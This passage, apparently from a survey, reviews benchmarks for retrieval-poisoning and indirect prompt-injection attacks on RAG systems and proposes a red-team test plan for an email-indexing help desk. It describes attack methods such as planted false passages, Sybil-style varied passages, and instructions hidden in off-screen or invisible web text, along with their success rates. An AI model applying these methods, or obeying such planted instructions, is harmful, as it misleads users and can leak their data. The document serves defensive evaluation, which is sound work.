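For most questions in the original dataset, the retriever returned only one correct passage, which left four places for planted text. The expanded versions supplied more correct passages that were also more similar to the questions. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that competition from genuine documents matters more than the size of the corpus.

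CorruptRAG held up best. On the medium expansion, its planted texts had a slightly lower RSB retrieval score than PoisonedRAG's (0.40 against 0.48), yet they changed more than four times as many answers. They must therefore have had more effect on the generator once retrieved. Five of RSB's eight authors also worked on CorruptRAG, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding correct text to the corpus as a simple defence. This defence suits facts that many sources repeat. A company's staff handbook that states a travel deadline only once is more like the original dataset, where the attacks worked. The company could repeat the deadline in several documents, but someone would have to update them all whenever the policy changed.

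TrustRAG did best among the defences. On the original Natural Questions, it cut every attack's success rate to 6% or less, though the paper describes its protection as limited. A perplexity filter had almost no effect. TrustRAG relies on the generator's own knowledge, so its figures may not carry over to private documents.

RSB also includes a case where defences seem to cause failures. Phantom, another attack that aims for refusals, was scored as successful on 0% of questions against the undefended system, 30% when the system paraphrased questions before searching, and 14% with RobustRAG. The score doesn't distinguish refusals caused by the planted text from those caused by the defence. Results in the original Phantom paper were much better, so the 0% may also reflect a problem in reproducing the attack.

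In side tests, Zhang and colleagues tried other system designs. Planted text was less effective in conversations with several turns, because the system rewrote each question before searching, and in FLARE, which skips retrieval when it isn't needed. Agents remained highly vulnerable. In another side test, all ten language models were vulnerable, though Claude was much less so than the others.

### Several attackers at once

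PoisonArena assumes that rival attackers will target the same valuable questions. For example, two console makers might both want to influence a model's answer about which console is better. Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks alone and then in random groups, with each attacker promoting a different false answer to the same question. They rotated the false answers among the attackers so that no attacker benefited from having an easier one.

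| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73.8% | 7.6% |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% |
| Corpus poisoning | 41.4% | 6.2% |

Some of this decline is unavoidable. If one of four equally strong attackers always fooled the system, each would succeed 25% of the time, but every answer would still be wrong. The second column therefore shows one attacker's success rate, and a company that wants to know the risk to its users has to add up the successes of all the attackers.

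Chen and colleagues rank the attacks with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each attack i a strength θᵢ and estimates the chance that it beats attack j:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

GASLITE has a strength of 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG 0.11, so GASLITE should win about 83% of their contests. AdvDecoding was much weaker than black-box PoisonedRAG when each was used alone, but its strength is slightly higher (−0.14 against −0.23). Under the model, AdvDecoding has only a 52% chance of beating black-box PoisonedRAG, yet it consistently won their direct contests. A single strength per attack can't fully describe how particular pairs interact.

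A company that doesn't expect attackers to compete with each other can still use two other parts of PoisonArena. One tests whether planted text still works when the question is reworded. GPT-4o wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the attackers could optimise on five of them and were tested on the other five. With no rival attack present, white-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 87% of the time and GASLITE 81%, so neither attack needed the exact wording of the user's question.

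PoisonArena's tests of defences are also useful, and they partly contradict RSB's. RobustRAG halved the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG in RSB, from 62% to 31%, but left it about the same in PoisonArena, at 76% compared with 74% undefended. TrustRAG reduced that attack's success rate to 5% in both benchmarks, but in PoisonArena it lowered GASLITE's only from 87% to 80%. RSB doesn't include GASLITE, so a company that relied on RSB alone would probably have too much confidence in TrustRAG.

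### Passages that seem to agree

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent sources. For each question, Lee and Kim had a language model write six passages that support the same false answer in different words. Their main set has 2,982 of these six-passage groups, for questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The scoring software classifies each response as the correct answer, the attacker's answer, some other wrong answer, or no answer.

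Varied wording made the attack more effective. Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of 500 questions when the six passages were nearly identical and 22.8% when their wording varied. A filter that looked for shared words caught all of the near-copies and none of the varied groups. But a filter that compared embeddings caught 85.8% of the varied groups while flagging 1.8% of legitimate pairs of passages on the same topic.

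The benchmark uses two pipelines with rerankers, which most RAG security tests lack. The software adds six planted passages to the candidates just before reranking, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the first search would find them. About four of the six reached the top ten, and the models gave the attacker's answer to between 15% and 22% of questions. These rates are probably lower than PoisonedRAG's partly because the top ten usually also contained correct evidence. The scoring is also strict, because a response must match an accepted answer exactly. Even without an attack, the models scored only 28% to 47%.

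Lee and Kim also ran a frozen-context test with six planted passages, two correct passages and two fillers. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B each gave the attacker's answer to 21% of questions, but GPT-OSS gave other wrong answers more often (41% against 24%), while Qwen more often declined to answer. They use this pair to show that models with the same attack success rate can differ in important ways. The argument is sound, but the example is weak because between 14% and 23% of GPT-OSS's responses ran past the length limit. The software counted these as wrong answers, which could explain most of the 17-point gap.

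The planted passages also vary in quality. In the paper's own hand check of 100 groups, 76 met its strict standard for supporting the false answer. The July 2026 version of the paper promised a public release but gave no download address.

SafeRAG includes a different form of repetition, which it calls silver noise. It breaks the correct passages into single facts and picks the one closest to the question. A language model then writes ten texts about that fact, and people keep eight of them. The texts repeat something true, but they can crowd out other facts that a full answer needs. A detector that looks for commands or falsehoods is unlikely to flag them.

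SafeRAG's other tasks use contradictory passages, subtle advertising and text that causes a denial of service. Xu and colleagues note that SafeRAG injects text at each stage of the pipeline, which should help a tester find the component that fails. Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't evaluate existing poisoning methods thoroughly, so it is a poor guide to the performance of known attacks.

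### Instructions hidden in web pages

Many systems index web pages and emails whose code contains text that readers never see, where an attacker can plant instructions. OpenRAG-Soc has 6,200 social-media-style pages, each paired with a harmless version for comparison. The software processes the pages, splits them into chunks, retrieves some and generates an answer. A detector then checks whether the model followed the planted instruction. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

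| Location of the instruction | No defence | HTML cleaned | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Invisible characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

HTML cleaning removes hidden text but has no effect on invisible characters, while character normalisation does the reverse. The last column adds a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage. Neither cleaning step had much effect on accessibility labels, so the citation rule probably accounts for most of the drop from 9.6% to 5.1%.

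The HTML cleaning step added only about 3% to the response time, and the two cleaning steps together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. But about half of the attacks that still succeeded used visible instructions, which no cleaning step would remove.

Guo and Wei also tested 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums, using both the original instructions and a set adapted to get past defences. The adapted set raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without defences and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all of them. Most of these benchmarks include less adaptive testing than this, though the attackers didn't know the system's prompt.

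The generators were older open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The paper is also unclear about its baseline. According to one passage, the prompt in every configuration included an instruction to ignore instructions in the retrieved text, but another passage describes the undefended system as using a standard prompt. A tester who reruns the benchmark should record which prompt the baseline used.

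### Tests that supply the hostile text

BIPIA was an early attempt to measure indirect injection at scale. According to Xu and colleagues, it covers five tasks and 250 attacker goals, with 86,250 test prompts, and varies where the instruction appears in the external content. It also measures how well the model performs its normal task. It has no retrieval step, so its success rates apply only to injected text that has already reached the model.

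The 847 cases have the same limitation, because each one pairs a user's question with hostile "retrieved" content and the paper names no retriever. Ramakrishnan and Balaji wrote 200 basic attacks and produced the rest by varying them. They call one of their five categories "direct injection", but its attacks are explicit commands in retrieved documents, which are usually called indirect injections.

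The paper's three layers of defence filter the retrieved text, separate it from the developer's instructions and check the response. Together they reduced the average attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%. The paper also reports that the system kept 94.3% of its normal performance, but that figure is based partly on MMLU and HellaSwag, general tests of language models that don't involve retrieval. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the filter removes useful documents. The false-positive rate of 5.7% on 500 harmless contexts is more relevant.

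The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, date from 2023, and the attacks don't adapt to the defences. The cases are still useful as a quick check after a developer changes the prompt or the model. A good result would show that the system handles familiar commands.

### Gaps in the benchmarks

None of the published results from these seven benchmarks covers a frontier model from 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. Among the newest models tested are Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, in PoisonArena. System cards partly fill this gap for injected instructions, but not for false statements. Few of the benchmarks include a reranker. RSB's default system and OpenRAG-Soc don't have one, and the Sybil benchmark has two but skips the search that normally comes before them.

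Few evaluations use an attacker who knows the defence. In a review of work published up to April 2026, Xu and colleagues name only two defences, RobustRAG and RAGShield, as notable exceptions. They also found no common software for testing any defence against a standard set of attacks. Differences between set-ups could explain why RobustRAG's results differ between RSB and PoisonArena.

Most benchmarks also give the attacker the questions in advance. Of the 15 evaluation studies in the review, only KE-Bench focuses on unknown targets, and it measures how much of a private corpus an attacker can extract. PoisonArena's paraphrases partly simulate unknown questions, but the attacker still knows each question's topic. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, call for tests with more varied questions and retrieval settings, and with corpora that change over time, as a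 mailbox does every day.

### Tests for a help desk that indexes email

Suppose a company's assistant searches the staff handbook and all incoming email. A reranker passes five chunks to a 2026 frontier model, which can send messages. The likely attacker is an outsider who can email the company but doesn't know which embedding model it uses. This attacker might want to get an employee's bank details or make employees believe a false deadline.

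**Retrieval comes first**, because it is cheap to test and its results show where to look next. The tester collects 100 real questions and asks colleagues to reword each one twice, for 300 queries in all. An outside account then sends four kinds of email for each question:

- an instruction on an unrelated subject
- an instruction surrounded by text on the right subject
- a false answer on the right subject
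- the same false answer with the question in front

The tester puts each kind in its own copy of the index, so the four don't compete with one another. This takes 1,200 searches, none of which uses the generator. OpenRAG-Soc is the best published starting point because it follows text from the original page to the answer, and because many emails contain the same kind of code as web pages. The tester replaces its pages with the company's mail, adds the reranker and records which chunks get through. Comparing the three wordings of each question also shows how sensitive retrieval is to phrasing.

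The tester next measures obedience. If a planted email reaches the generator in 240 of the 1,200 searches, the tester needs to generate answers for only those 240 to calculate the end-to-end success rate. The tester then runs a frozen-context test with the emails from LLMail-Inject, which resemble office correspondence and have worked on fairly recent models. They suit the help desk better than BIPIA or the 847 cases do. The log of sent messages shows whether an attack succeeded.

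**The third test is whether the generator believes false statements.** RSB supplies two suitable methods, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, which the tester applies to questions about company policy whose answers the generator couldn't have learned in training. One run uses a single planted email per question, and another uses five with varied wording, as in the Sybil benchmark. The tester should borrow that benchmark's four categories without its exact-match rule. The tester should also report questions with one correct chunk separately from those with several, because RSB's results suggest that the two will differ greatly.

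The tester should evaluate defences last. The obvious one to try first is cleaning the code and characters of incoming mail, which added little overhead in OpenRAG-Soc. The tester should rerun all the questions, with and without planted emails, to catch any errors the defence introduces. Running the defence on a month of ordinary mail gives the false-positive rate, which matters more for a help desk than for most systems because suppliers and customers constantly send legitimate requests that resemble instructions. Someone who knows the defences should then rewrite the failed attacks over several rounds.

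The company can skip PoisonArena's tests of competing attackers, because outsiders are unlikely to compete to change the system's answer about its travel deadline. SafeRAG's advertising task is worth adding if suppliers might use email to influence purchasing advice.

The help desk has three features that none of these benchmarks covers. First, its index mixes a handbook that few people can edit with email that anyone can send, so the tester has to check whether the assistant treats them differently. Second, email has permissions, and the assistant might use a message to one employee when answering another. Third, email has threads, and an outsider's reply might quote a genuine policy just above a false correction, leaving both in one chunk.

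The third feature is that real policy changes also arrive by email. The tester therefore needs pairs of notices, one genuine and one false, that announce a new deadline in similar words. Without these pairs, an assistant that ignores all email could pass every poisoning test but still give employees the old deadline after a real change.
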